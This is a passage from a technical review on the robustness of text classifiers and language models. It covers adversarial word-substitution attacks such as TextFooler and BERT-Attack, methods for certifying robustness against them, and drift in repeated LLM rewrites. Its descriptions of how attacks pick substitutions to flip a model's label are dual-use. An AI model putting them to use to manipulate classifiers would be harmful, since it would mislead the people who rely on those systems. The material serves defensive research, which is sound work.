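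Suppose I is 300 characters and s is 0.5. A text of 1,000 characters then shrinks to 800 after 50 rounds and 700 after 100, and texts of any length approach 600 characters. A developer could fit the same line to a score for certainty or strength of praise. If the attractor were strong, mild and severe complaints would probably end up sounding alike. Attractors were weakest when models were told to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, and stronger when they could take inspiration from it or continue it.

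### Sudden losses

Laban and colleagues gave 19 models a harder task than paraphrasing. Each model carried out pairs of opposite edits, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by category and then merging them again. A perfect model would restore the original after every pair, so any difference counts as damage. After ten pairs, or 20 interactions, the three best models had lost an average of 25% of the content. GPT 5.4 scored as follows:

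| Interactions | Score against the original | Points lost in the latest pair of edits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.3 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 89.3 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 79.4 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 73.1 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 71.5 | 0.6 |

The last column is the difference between successive scores. It misses cases where one error replaces another, so it is not quite a stepwise comparison. Still, it shows how misleading recent changes can be. The final pair of edits lowered the score by only 0.6 points, when it had already fallen by 28.5. In a longer run, the score fell to 58.7 after 100 interactions and showed no sign of levelling off.

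These averages fall gradually because sudden losses came at different times in different runs. A run typically kept nearly everything in some rounds, then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single pair of edits. Losses of at least ten points made up 81% of GPT 5.4's total damage, and 55% of its runs had at least one such loss within 20 interactions. Developers should therefore plot individual texts as well as the average.

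A sudden loss happens at one identifiable step, unlike the gradual change in a sorites. A strict stepwise check can catch it, but only in the round where it happens. If the check misses it, later versions will keep the damaged text, as they did with Zeng's wrong name.

Scores from short tests don't reliably predict scores over long chains. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 after two interactions, but 48.3 and 64.1 after 20. The absolute scores also become outdated quickly as new models are released. GPT-4o, from November 2024, finished with 14.7, compared with 71.5 for GPT 5.4, from March 2026.

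Some chains lose little. When Zeng had a strong model pass on briefings of twelve facts, at least 97.3% of the facts survived six rounds in every format. The small model kept only 61% to 82%. Zeng concludes that chains lose heavily when the model is weak or when each step has to transform the content, as the ledger edits do.

### What reduces the drift

Lowering the temperature reduces random changes. When Mohamed and colleagues translated 30 news articles through French at a temperature close to 0, accuracy slipped a little in the first two rounds and then held steady, but at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. A low temperature doesn't remove bias, however. Belem and colleagues, who tested only single rewrites, found that always choosing the most probable word made changes in certainty more common, mostly by making claims more confident.

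**Stricter instructions** help more reliably, though they don't solve the problem. Mohamed and colleagues got the best results from a prompt that forbade adding, omitting or modifying any detail. Zeng told the models to convey every fact and to copy numbers, names and codes exactly. All the facts then survived six rounds with the strong model, and 82% did with the small one. Belem and colleagues took a request to paraphrase a scientific finding and added instructions to keep the meaning, invent nothing and preserve the level of certainty. The share of single rewrites that changed the certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. The remaining changes raised and lowered the certainty about equally often, so they might cancel out better over a long chain, but 40% is still a high rate for one step.

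In experiments by Laban and colleagues, letting GPT 5.4 edit files and run code lowered its final score from 71.5 to 68.3, while removing irrelevant documents raised it to 77.8. Document length had a larger effect. After 20 interactions, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000.

Access to the original text made the largest difference in a related task. In *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), an AI agent read a long document in chunks, collected twelve facts and periodically condensed its notes. When it could still look things up in the document, it recalled about 95% of the facts, however often it had condensed its notes. When it had only its latest summary, it recalled between 33% and 56%, and did worst when it condensed most often.

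Someone who needs many paraphrases can apply the same idea by having the model rewrite the stored original every time, so that each paraphrase is only one step from the original. This isn't possible when each edit has to build on the last, as when several people revise a contract in turn. Then the software can keep a list of facts that no edit should change and check every new version against it.

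## How certified methods combine word substitutions and check them all

Certified methods calculate how far any permitted combination of word substitutions could move a classifier's output, and issue a certificate if that is not far enough to change the label. The certificate covers even rewritten texts that nobody has produced yet, which developers cannot compare with the original.

### Sets in which every word varies independently

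The perturbation set of Jia and colleagues, in which all the words may change at once, is a product of word lists:

B(x) = S(x, 1) × S(x, 2) × … × S(x, L),

where S(x, i) is the list for position i of a text x, including the original word, and L is the number of words. Each choice is independent of the others, so the lengths of the lists multiply. That is why the median film review had 10³¹ versions. One review had 10²⁷¹.

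Choosing each substitution independently makes the set of combinations enormous, but it also makes the worst case easier to find. Suppose a simple classifier gives each word a score and calls a review positive if the scores add up to more than zero. A program can find the lowest possible total by picking the lowest-scoring word from each list, because no choice affects the scores of the other words. With three words on each of 20 lists, it looks up 60 scores instead of calculating 3.5 billion totals.

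Suppose a 20-word review scores 1.0 and no single substitution lowers the score by more than 0.15. Six substitutions can lower it by at most 0.90, so the score stays positive and the label can't change. Seven could lower it by as much as 1.05, to −0.05, so the label can't be certified for seven. It might still stay the same, because 0.15 is only an upper limit and most substitutions may lower the score by much less. To certify the label when all 20 words may change at once, the limits must average less than 0.05 per word.

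The calculation directly accounts for the combined effect of the substitutions on the classifier's score, but it does not establish whether the texts in the set still mean the same thing.

### From a box of word vectors to a bound on the output

In a neural network, the effect of one substitution can depend on the others, so simple addition no longer works. Interval bound propagation, a method that Jia and colleagues took over from image classification, replaces every number in the network's calculation with a range that is certain to contain it:

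1. For each position in the text, take the vectors of all the allowed words and find the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. These ranges form a box around the vectors.
2. At a layer that calculates weighted sums, get the highest possible result by multiplying positive weights by the highest inputs and negative weights by the lowest. Do the reverse for the lowest result.
3. At an activation function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, apply the function to both ends of the range. This is enough because the function never falls as its input rises.
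4. Continue to the final score. If the whole range lies on the correct side of zero, every text in the set gets the right label.

For example, let the one-word review "good" have two substitutes, "fine" and "decent", and let the first layer calculate h = x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5:

| Word | x₁ | x₂ | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| fine | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| decent | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The box runs from 0.5 to 0.8 in the first coordinate and from 0.2 to 0.5 in the second. The highest possible h is 0.8 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, and the lowest is 0.5 − 1.0 + 0.5 = 0. ReLU leaves both unchanged. If the final score is h + 0.3, it must lie between 0.3 and 1.2, so the review gets a certificate.

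The calculated range for h is wider than necessary, since the three words only produce values from 0.1 to 0.7. The range starts at 0 because one corner of the box combines the first coordinate of "decent" with the second coordinate of "fine", although no word has that vector. If the final score were h − 0.05, all three words would still score above zero, but the calculated range would start at −0.05 and there would be no certificate. The method can therefore fail to certify a prediction that none of the allowed substitutions would change.

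This excess width can grow from layer to layer, and in an ordinary network it soon makes the ranges useless. Jia and colleagues therefore trained their classifiers to keep the ranges narrow, by minimising both the ordinary error and the worst-case error that the bounds allow. They began with small boxes and gradually enlarged them. Using full-size boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy by five percentage points. They also had the network learn to transform the word vectors before the boxes were drawn, so that each list of words would fit more tightly in its box. Without this step, they couldn't get a convolutional classifier, which processes a text through short windows, above 52.2%.

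The choice of training made an enormous difference to the convolutional classifier's results on film reviews:

| Training | Accuracy under a search attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly edited reviews added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The share of reviews that a classifier gets right in every version lies between the two columns, because an attack can miss a harmful version and a bound can be too loose. For the last classifier, the columns differ by less than one percentage point, but its accuracy on unedited reviews fell from 89% to 81%. Computing the certificates for a thousand reviews took 5 seconds, while the search attack on the same reviews took over three hours.

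Training with interval bounds also changed how the classifier failed. The attack often had to replace many words before the ordinary classifier changed its label. Against the classifier trained with interval bounds, it either succeeded after a couple of replacements or failed. The remaining errors therefore came mostly from a few sensitive words and hardly ever from many small changes adding up.

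### Limiting the number of substitutions

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, allow at most δ substitutions per text. A box can't represent this limit, because any box that covers a change at each position also covers all those changes together.

They used a different shape. Let x₀ be the original text, with its word vectors joined end to end, and let p be a version with exactly one substitution. For each such version, the method stretches the difference from the original by a factor of δ:

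z = x₀ + δ(p − x₀).

The region spanned by x₀ and these stretched points contains every text with up to δ substitutions. For example, if δ = 2 and p and q each have one substitution, at different positions, then the text with both substitutions is x₀ + (p − x₀) + (q − x₀). This is halfway between the stretched points x₀ + 2(p − x₀) and x₀ + 2(q − x₀).

For the simple classifier with a score of 1.0, this region gives a lowest score of 1.0 − 0.15δ, so again six substitutions are safe and seven are not. The region overestimates the harm when substitutions differ in their effect. If the three most harmful ones lower the score by 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, the total drop is 0.30, but the stretched region allows for 0.45. The region is smaller when the vectors of synonyms lie close together. When Huang and colleagues switched to counter-fitted vectors, the number of texts they could certify rose by up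 to 33.2%.

With a small budget, a program can also simply try everything. Huang and colleagues used single sentences from film reviews, and with up to three synonym substitutions, no sentence had more than 5,136 versions. They ran their classifiers on all of them:

| Training | Unedited sentences | Under a search attack | Correct on every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
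| With attacked sentences added | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| With interval bounds | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

The attack gave a close estimate of worst-case accuracy for synonyms but not for typos, where a sentence could have as many as 1.4 million versions. One classifier, trained on attacked sentences, was right on 74.9% of sentences under the attack but on only 25.8% when Huang and colleagues tried every version. Testing with an attack alone can therefore greatly overestimate robustness.

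A developer whose texts are short and who allows only two or three synonym substitutions per text may therefore not need a certified method. Running every version through the classifier gives an exact answer and works with any classifier. But the computation grows quickly with the length of the text. A review of 215 words with two substitutes for each word has about 13 million versions with up to three substitutions.

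### Certifying by random substitution

Interval bounds require access to the network's internals and usually special training. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certifies a classifier using only its outputs. Its perturbation set allows substitutions at up to R positions. R therefore limits the Hamming distance from the original, which is the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ.

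The method builds a new classifier around the old one. The new classifier replaces every word of the text with a random word from that word's noise set, which can include the word itself, and runs the old classifier on the result. It does this many times and returns the most common label. The certificate applies to this "smoothed" classifier, not to the old one.

Suppose an attacker replaces "hot" with "warm". If the two words have nearly the same noise set, the random versions of the two texts will be nearly the same too, and so will the votes. Let the overlap of a word be the share of its noise set that it has in common with the noise set of a synonym, taking the synonym for which this share is smallest. For R substitutions, the method takes the R smallest overlaps in the text, q₁ to q_R. The share of votes for any label can then change by at most

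q = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_R.

In the worst case, the leading label loses q and the runner-up gains q, so a certificate requires a gap of more than 2q between them.

If every word has an overlap of 0.98, ten substitutions give q = 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.18, so the gap must be more than 0.37. With only two labels, the leading label needs just over 68% of the votes. For 100 substitutions, q is about 0.87 and the required gap is 1.73, which is impossible because a gap can't exceed 1. At this overlap, no text can be certified for more than 34 substitutions, and certifying 34 requires an almost unanimous vote. Ye and colleagues proved that nobody can improve this bound knowing only the classifier's vote shares.

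#### Where the noise comes from

Despite this arithmetic, Ye and colleagues set R to the full length of the text in their experiments. This can work because of how they chose the noise sets. For each word, they collected every word joined to it by a chain of synonyms and kept the K most similar. If a chain joins fewer than K words, all of those words get the same noise set, so their overlap is exactly 1 and swapping one for another uses up none of the gap. A word without synonyms also has an overlap of 1. Only words in larger groups, such as the class of 19,122 that Jia and colleagues found, use up any of the gap.

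The noise draws from a wider set of replacements than the attacker can use, because each of the attacker's replacements must be a direct synonym of the original word. If only neighbouring temperature words are synonyms, the attacker can turn "hot" into "boiling" or "warm", but the noise can also turn it into "cold".

A larger K makes the noise sets overlap more but also garbles the text more. Ye and colleagues measured both effects on film reviews with a convolutional classifier:

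| K | Accuracy on unedited reviews | Certified accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% | 22.9 |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% | 11.2 |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% | 6.9 |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% | 2.4 |

At K = 1,000, nearly every review that the classifier gets right also has a certificate, but it gets far fewer right.

On the same reviews and substitution table, interval bounds certified 79.7% with Jia and colleagues' method and 78.7% with Huang and colleagues' method. Jia and colleagues had reported 74.2% with their own table, so certified accuracies can be compared only when the perturbation sets are the same. Random substitution also works with large pretrained models, and with BERT it certified 87.4%. An ordinary BERT classifier was right on 91% of unedited reviews but on only 20.1% under the TextFooler attack. Only 24.9% of Amazon reviews got both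 a correct label and a certificate.

These certificates are statistical because a program can't run all the random versions. It estimates the vote shares from a sample, so each certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99%.

### Mixing several kinds of edit

People also drop words, repeat them and mistype them. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, introduced a notation for sets that mix such edits:

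{(T₁, δ₁), …, (Tₙ, δₙ)}.

Each T is a kind of edit, defined by a pattern for where it applies and a rule for what to put there. Each δ is the maximum number of times a program may use that edit. With up to two deletions of common words such as "are" and "at", "They are at school" can become "They at school", "They are school" or "They school". With one synonym for "nice" and one swap of neighbouring vowels, "This house is nice" has six versions, including "This huose is pleasant".

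No piece of the text may take part in two edits, so a program can't swap the vowels of "pleasant" after inserting it. Like Jia and colleagues' ban on repeated substitution, this rule prevents chains of edits to the same piece, but edits to different pieces can still accumulate. Each kind of edit has its own budget, and these add up, so a set that allows two edits of each of three kinds allows six in all.

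Interval bounds suit edits that leave the length of the text unchanged. A deletion shifts every later word, and the boxes no longer line up. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained their classifiers in a mixed way, using interval bounds for synonyms and a search for the most harmful deletions and repetitions. They then tested sentences from film reviews by running every version:

| Edits allowed, up to two of each | Correct on every version, ordinary training | Correct on every version, mixed training |
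|---|---|---|
| Deleted common words, synonyms | 64.4% | 71.2% |
| Repeated words, synonyms | 47.9% | 62.7% |
| All three | 42.4% | 59.8% |

Accuracy on unedited sentences fell from 82.4% to between 77.7% and 79.9%. When the limit on synonyms rose from one to four, with up to two deletions, the share of sentences that models got right in every version fell by 1.4% with the mixed training and by at least 4.2% with the older forms of training.

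These figures are exact, but they are not certificates, and running every version is not always feasible. For a sentence of 56 tokens, four deletions and two synonyms give at most 68,002 versions. For a text of 300 characters, four deleted characters and one mistyped one give more than 20 billion. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes ARC, a later method that certifies recurrent networks (which read a text one word at a time) against programmed edits of this sort. Bouri and colleagues note that ARC becomes less effective as the number of permitted substitutions rises.

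### Certification in 2025 and 2026

Recent work covers more kinds of edit and larger models, though often with small budgets.

#### Edit distance

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Limiting this distance is a natural way to limit mixed edits. *CERT-ED* (2024) certifies a smoothed classifier for every text within a given distance. Replacements are the worst case because the bound counts each one as both a deletion and an insertion, so a text that is safe against r replacements is safe against any r edits.

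In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) train a convolutional classifier so that one edit can change its output by at most a fixed amount. They can then calculate the number of safe edits from a single run, without random sampling. This is about 10,000 times faster than earlier methods. On news articles, the method certified 38.8% of texts against one edit and 13.9% against two.

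#### Language models

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applied random substitution to GPT-3.5, now a very old model, using only the model's answers. Each random version of a text keeps some of the words and replaces the rest with similar ones. On average, the method certified answers against 3.51 changed words in a news article, 1.58 in a sentence from a film review and 1.16 in a mathematics problem.

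Such numbers are small partly because the budget counts changed words without requiring the new words to be synonyms. One change could turn "good" into "terrible", which a useful classifier should react to. They are also small because a few changes affect many of the random versions. Suppose a sentence has 20 words and each random version keeps four of them. If an attacker changes one word, 20% of the versions will include it. With two changed words, 37% will include at least one, and with three, 51% will. If every version with a changed word could get a different answer, the gap in the vote would have to be more than twice these percentages, which is impossible for three changes because the gap can't exceed 100%.

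To certify more, Wang and colleagues multiply the chance by a factor for how often a changed word alters the answer. They estimate this factor from the answers to the original text, assuming that those answers don't depend on which words a version keeps. That is a strong assumption, since one word can decide whether a film review is positive. Their proof also treats each random version as depending only on the words it keeps, although a program needs the removed word to look up a synonym for it. Finally, the certificates apply to a shortened text containing only the words a language model ranked as most important, and a substitution might change that ranking. The results are better read as estimates of robustness than as proofs.

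*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) certifies encoders, the type of network that BERT uses, for all vectors within a radius ε of the original, and looks for the largest safe ε. This covers a substitution only if the new word's vector lies within that radius, so a developer would have to compare ε with the distances in the substitution table. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) gives one certificate that covers both up to d changed tokens in a text and a continuous change of size ε in a second input.

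#### Limits on slope and curvature

Some recent work still uses the product set of 2019. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) limits how steeply a classifier's output can change with its input. Bouri and colleagues add a limit on its curvature, which is how quickly the slope itself can change. If δⱼ is the change in the jth coordinate of the input, they show that the output F changes by at most

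Σ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|,

where M limits the slope and T the curvature. The second sum runs over pairs of coordinates, so it grows faster than the first as more words change. But since M already limits the slope at every point, the first sum is enough by itself when the set of possible inputs is a box. The second sum can't make the guarantee any tighter. Its value lies in training, where penalising curvature made classifiers harder to attack.

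Bouri and colleagues report a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% on a Yahoo dataset. They ran a search attack on 1,000 texts that the classifier had labelled correctly and counted how many kept their label, so the figure is not the share of texts with a certificate. The same classifier was right on only 63.3% of unedited texts, which suggests that about 57% of all texts would be labelled correctly and survive the attack. The typo experiment of Huang and colleagues shows that surviving one attack can be very different from being safe on every version.

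#### Boxes around whole sentences

Casadio and colleagues build each set from many rewrites of a sentence rather than from lists of words. They produce the rewrites by changing characters and words and by asking a language model to rephrase the sentence, then turn each rewrite into a single vector. The set is the smallest box that contains all these vectors.

A box around sentence vectors handles paraphrase, which substitution tables can't, but it doesn't guarantee that combinations of allowed edits are included. A product set that allows two substitutions separately also includes the text with both, by definition, but the vector of a text with two allowed edits may fall outside the box. A developer can check any particular sentence by computing its vector, but can't know the result in advance for all of them. The box can also contain vectors of sentences with a different meaning.

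*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Casadio and three co-authors made from this method for a yearly competition between verification programs. The benchmark uses requests for medical advice and questions about whether a chatbot is human. For each of 1,080 boxes in 30 dimensions, the programs have 20 seconds to decide whether a small classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. The classifier has only two layers, and the proof doesn't cover the much larger model that turns sentences into vectors. According to the benchmark's description, verification research has notably neglected language compared with vision.

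In 2026 the competition also changed its rules on how strictly a counterexample must stay within such a set. Earlier rules accepted a counterexample that broke the specified limits by a tiny amount, to allow for rounding errors. Ladner and colleagues explain that one program could therefore prove a classifier safe within the limits while another got credit for a failure just outside them. The new rules apply the input limits exactly and allow a small tolerance only for rounding in the network's output.

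## Deciding how many substitutions to allow

A certificate shows that a classifier's answer stays the same across a perturbation set, but whoever defines that set must decide how many substitutions a text can undergo before its meaning changes. The classifier's margin limits how many substitutions can be certified, but even that number may be enough to change the text's meaning.

### Four small steps in one direction

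Four substitutions turn "Most critics loved this often funny film" into "Many critics liked this sometimes amusing film". Each new word is one step from the word it replaces, so there is no chain of substitutions, and an editor might accept any one of the changes alone. But all four weaken the praise. The original is a recommendation, while the new version could describe a film that most people would skip. Checking the new sentence for errors wouldn't help much, because it claims less than the original and is true in nearly every case where the original is true.

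Four other substitutions give "Many critics adored this sometimes hilarious film". Two weaken the praise and two strengthen it, so the sentence is about as favourable as before. But the edits cancel out only in their effect on the overall praise, so someone who wants to know how many critics liked the film has still lost information.

An attack program designed to get a positive review labelled negative will tend to choose weaker praise with every substitution. If each substitution were equally likely to strengthen or weaken the praise, all four would weaken it only once in 16 times. Jia and colleagues illustrate substitutions that should keep a review's sentiment by changing "best" to "better", "made" to "delivered" and "films" to "movies". "Better" is already weaker than "best", and their perturbation set allows any number of such changes.

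### Estimating how many attacks preserve meaning

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) make the most direct attempt to get from single substitutions to whole texts. They trained BERT to classify news items and Yelp reviews, then ran four attacks on 1,000 texts of each kind. Besides TextFooler and BAE, they used PWWS, which takes synonyms from WordNet, and BERT-Attack, which takes words that BERT predicts for the position.

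They then paid online workers to judge single substitutions. For each attack, the workers saw 100 word pairs without context and 100 substitutions within a short passage, and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the change preserved the meaning. In a trial run, many workers misread the question and agreed that "bad" could replace "good", so the researchers added a note that the two words had to mean the same thing, not just fit the same sentence.

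Hauser and colleagues called a substitution valid if its average rating was above 5, which stands for "somewhat agree", and a text valid if all its substitutions were. If a share p of single substitutions is valid, a text with i substitutions is valid with probability pⁱ. Averaging over all successful attacks gives

P(valid) = Σ P(i) × pⁱ,

where P(i) is the share of successful attacks that changed i words. The results, with ratings for substitutions shown in a passage, were as follows:

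| Attack | Average rating | Substitutions rated above 5 | Estimated share of valid texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | About 4% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | Slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | Under 2% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | About 1% |

They concluded that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks did not preserve meaning.

Most of this failure comes from poor substitutions rather than too many of them. At TextFooler's 24%, even a text with a single edit would be invalid about three times out of four. PWWS scored 3.83 when workers saw only the two words but 2.70 when they saw the passage, which suggests that its synonyms often belong to the wrong sense of the original word. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) likewise found that most of the WordNet synonyms among an attack's candidate words did not match the original word's sense.

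Even if 95% of substitutions were valid, the formula implies that only about 60% of texts would still be valid after ten edits and 36% after twenty.

### Whether the estimate is too generous

The formula treats the substitutions in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false, but argue for two reasons that the true share of valid texts is probably even lower than the formula gives.

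Three of the four attacks choose the gentlest substitution available once they are close to success, so the last edit tends to be more likely to be valid than the earlier ones. Suppose a text has two edits that are valid with probabilities 0.08 and 0.40. Their average is 0.24, so the formula gives 0.24², or 5.8%, but the chance that both are valid is only 3.2%. For texts with a single edit, the formula's figure is instead too low, because that edit is also the last one and its chance of being valid is 40%, not 24%. Most of the valid texts have very few edits, which weakens the argument that the formula overestimates validity.

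Their other reason is that readers who accept each change separately may still reject the text that contains them all. They assume this without testing it, but the film review is an example. The formula estimates the risk that at least one substitution is bad but leaves out the combined effect of acceptable ones, so it counts "Many critics liked this sometimes amusing film" as valid whenever readers accept each of the four substitutions.

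Assuming independence could also make the estimate too low, because some texts may be easier to reword than others. Suppose substitutions are valid with probability 0.44 in half the texts and 0.04 in the other half. The average is still 0.24, but 9.8% of texts with two edits would be valid, compared with the formula's 5.8%. The overall direction of the error is therefore uncertain, but the ratings are so low that the main conclusion would hold even after a fairly large correction.

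### Working backwards from a target

A developer can turn the formula round and ask how good each substitution must be. For 90% of texts with n edits to be valid, each edit must be valid with probability 0.9^(1/n). The last column shows how many randomly chosen substitutions people would have to judge, without finding a single bad one, to establish that probability with 95% confidence:

| Edits per text | Required probability for each edit | Substitutions to judge |
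|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9000 | 29 |
| 4 | 0.9740 | 114 |
| 10 | 0.9895 | 285 |
| 20 | 0.9947 | 569 |

With ten edits per text, at most about one substitution in 95 can be bad, and with twenty, at most one in 190. Few substitution tables are likely to be that good. Annotators in Bhagat and Hovy's study accepted 95% of synonym substitutions, and at that rate the formula allows only two edits per text.

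A 90% target is lenient for a certificate, because the other 10% of the texts are still in the perturbation set and the classifier must give them the original label too. Heavily edited texts are also common in the set. In the earlier example of a 20-word text with two substitutes per word, the average version changes more than 13 words if there is no budget. With a budget of three changes, 9,120 of the 9,921 allowed versions change exactly three words, so it makes sense to judge a budget by texts that use all of it.

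### Limiting the number or share of words

The simplest budget is a maximum number of changed words. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) sets it at 20 for one of its attacks, while *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) allows 50 in film reviews and 25 in news items. Certified methods also use such limits, and Huang and colleagues trained their classifiers for three substitutions and tested them with one to six. A count is easy to explain and enforce, and a small one may let a developer check every allowed version of a text. But a fixed count doesn't adjust for text length. News items in the standard dataset average about 44 words, so 25 changes could replace more than half of a typical one.

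Limiting the percentage of words that can be changed allows more substitutions in longer texts. Alzantot and colleagues set the limit at 20%, and *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) used the same limit for two more attacks. BERT-Attack allows up to 40%. *Modeling Adversarial Attack on Pre-trained Language Models as Sequential Decision Making* (2023) keeps the percentage below 40% for semantic consistency.

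Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, point out that most attacks set no limit on the share of words they change, and that some change every word. They chose limits of 30% for news items and 10% for film reviews after plotting how a classifier's accuracy under attack fell as the limit rose. This is a reasonable way to compare defences fairly, but it doesn't show that readers would find the same meaning in a news item with 30% of its words changed.

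The limits differ greatly in what they allow:

| Limit | Changes allowed in the seven-word film sentence | Changes allowed in a 200-word review |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 7 | 20 |
| 10% | 0 | 20 |
| 20% | 1 | 40 |
| 40% | 2 | 80 |

Limiting substitutions to a share of the words still allows them all to fall in one place. Ten per cent of a 200-word review is enough to replace every word of a 20-word sentence, which may be the one that gives the verdict. A developer could prevent this by also limiting the substitutions in each sentence.

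### Limiting the total distance

A limit on the number of substitutions treats a perfect synonym and a barely acceptable one alike. Another option is to limit the total distance from the original. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a distance meant to measure a difference in meaning depends on the model that turns the texts into vectors.

In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) use a summed budget in certification. Replacing a word with its closest synonym counts as 1, with its second closest as 2, and so on. They explain that a budget of 200 for a 50-word text lets every word change to any of its four closest synonyms. But an attacker could use the same budget to change 20 words to their tenth-closest synonyms, or a single word to its 200th-closest if its synonym list is long enough. A summed budget therefore needs a separate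 limit for each word. Ranks can also be misleading, because one word's closest synonym may be nearly perfect while another's is distant in meaning.

Adding up the distances of single words ignores their direction, so a summed budget can't be expected to separate the weakened film review from the mixed one. Comparing the whole edited text with the original could in principle. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) describes an attack that keeps replacing words until the similarity to the original falls to a set level or the label changes. The last replacement can take the similarity slightly below that level, so someone defining a perturbation set should reject any replacement that does this.

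When Hauser and colleagues made the TextFooler attack compare each version with the original text instead of the previous version, at the same similarity threshold, its success rate fell from 85% to 25% on news items and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews. Removing the similarity check entirely had raised the rates only from 85% to 89% and from 90% to 91%, so comparing each version with the previous one had hardly restricted the attack.

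A limit on total distance also needs a measure that responds to accumulated changes of meaning. *Distance-to-Distance Ratio* (2026) compared sentences containing synonyms with sentences containing random replacement words. A measure that averages the word vectors hardly distinguished the two. Another, based on the vector at the end of the sentence, quickly got worse at distinguishing them as edits accumulated. The paper's own measure distinguished them.

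### Two proposals without a track record

**Tightening the threshold for each word as the number of changes rises** seems to be only a proposal so far. Suppose the total allowance is 1.0 and no substitute may be more than 0.5 from the original word. The limit for each substitute would then be 0.5 in a text with two changes, 0.25 with four and 0.1 with ten. This keeps the total within 1.0, as a summed budget would, and also stops a few poor substitutions from using up the allowance in a text with many changes. Existing certified methods could check each number of changes separately, with its own substitution table. The drawback is that many words have no substitute within 0.1.

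The nearest precedent, *LexiMark* (2025), uses a strict but fixed threshold. It marks texts by replacing some of their words, and it moved to a similarity threshold of 0.95 after finding that 0.8 and 0.9 did not preserve meaning well enough. Hauser and colleagues found that workers were more likely to accept a substitution when the two words had more similar vectors, which supports tightening the threshold. Their ratings covered only 100 substitutions in context per attack, too few to show what threshold would achieve a probability of 0.9895.

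**A ban on several edits along the same scale** also appears untried in published attacks and certificates. It addresses the film review most directly. The scale has to come from the task. In a dictionary, "most", "loved", "often" and "funny" belong to four different scales, so a rule based on those would allow all four edits. If the scale is strength of praise, the rule allows only one.

A developer can certify this rule by using interval bounds to check several perturbation sets in turn. A 20-word text would need 20 sets, each of which allows the full list of substitutes at one position and only neutral substitutes, such as "movie" for "film", everywhere else. Together these sets contain exactly the texts with at most one edit along the scale.

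It is hard to decide which substitutes are neutral. Replacing "most" with "many" weakens the praise in "Most critics loved it" but weakens the criticism in "Most critics hated it", so a single label for the word pair won't fit every sentence. A strict ban on substitutes that aren't neutral also rejects "Many critics adored this sometimes hilarious film", although the praise is about as strong as in the original. A developer could instead limit the net shift along the scale from criticism to praise, but would then need to know the size of each shift as well as its direction.

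### Different budgets for meaning and for labels

How many substitutions to allow also depends on whether the edited text has to keep its full meaning or only its label. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people reviews of up to 50 words, edited by nine attacks. When an attack had changed more words, people thought the text preserved less of the original meaning. But the number of changes did not correlate with whether they gave the review its original label, positive or negative. Overall, they gave the original label to 72% of the edited reviews, compared with 89% of unedited ones.

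This suggests that a single bad substitution is often enough to make a label wrong, so for a sentiment classifier, removing bad entries from the substitution table may matter more than lowering the budget. It doesn't show that extra edits are harmless. Attacks stop when the classifier changes its answer, so the texts with few changes may be those where one substitution reversed the sentiment. The survey also covered only sentiment, and much of a text's meaning is irrelevant to that task. A developer has good reason to choose a much smaller budget for medical instructions or a contract, where changing "most" to "many" could matter.

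## Checking that heavily edited texts still mean the same

Estimates of how many substitutions a text can have before its meaning changes are based mostly on judgments of single substitutions. To find out whether texts with many substitutions still mean the same, a developer has to ask readers or find a program whose ratings of such texts match readers' ratings.

### Testing a perturbation set with readers

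A test with readers takes four steps:

1. Sample texts that use the whole budget. If the set allows ten substitutions, each sampled text should have ten. Some should be random and some should come from an attack program, because a certificate covers the worst texts in the set as well as the typical ones.
2. Show each text beside its original, with the changed words marked.
3. Ask whether the changes preserve the meaning, and tell readers what the text is for.
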